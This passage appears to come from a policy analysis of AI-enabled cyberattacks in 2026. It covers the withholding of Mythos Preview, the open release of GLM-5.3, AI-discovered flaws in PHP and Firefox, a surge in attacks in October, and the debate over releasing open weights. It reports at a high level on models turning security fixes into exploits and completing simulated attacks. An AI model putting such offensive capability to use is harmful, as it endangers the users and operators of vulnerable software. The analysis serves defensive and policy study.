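Later repairs suggest that many flaws were still unfixed. In October Microsoft issued its largest-ever update, which addressed more than 1,400 flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that researchers had apparently found many of them with Claude. The same month, a team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative fixed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. Over the preceding months, several researchers, all using AI, had discovered how to exploit PHP. Governments took some of their sites offline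 until they could install the fix, and the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to attack sites through the flaws.

In the invented example's terms, a month of preparation was probably still quite valuable when GLM-5.3 came out, because defenders had serious flaws left to fix after five months.

Slow updates waste some of the time gained by withholding a model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser through flaws for which Mozilla had written fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A writer in the security and law publication Lawfare had doubted that holding back Mythos for 90 days would achieve as much as people hoped, and asked whether software companies were fixing the flaws. The Firefox result suggests that they also need to deliver the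 fixes faster.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been fine?

In April, Nathan Lambert dismissed much of the alarm in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed and went further, concluding that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

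Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October". LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarizes a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Most reported 30% to 100% more attacks than a year earlier or than in other months of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day.

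Other firms in the survey saw less change. Rapid7 recorded 41% more attacks but no rise in critical incidents. Sophos and Huntress handled about as many cases as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Firms that sell protection benefit when customers are alarmed, so their reports of no increase are more persuasive.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim at the end of October but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" was too mild a word for a forced and expensive change in how people maintain software.

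Even before October, his original evidence couldn't show that delaying the release was unnecessary. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. If little went wrong in September, that preparation might have been the reason, and defenders wouldn't have had it in April.

Critics of open models also have trouble attributing October's surge in attacks to GLM-5.3. The surge came about two months after the model's weights appeared, but attackers also had closed models and other AI tools, and the firms' figures do not show which ones they used. Estimating how much of the rise depended on GLM-5.3 would require records from many attacks.

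OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions in September, too recently to judge the results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, while Astra completed nine of 10 in a different test (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). American government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. If the same lag applied to Astra, people could download a comparable model in about January 2027, although AISI's warning about relying on past lags applies here too.
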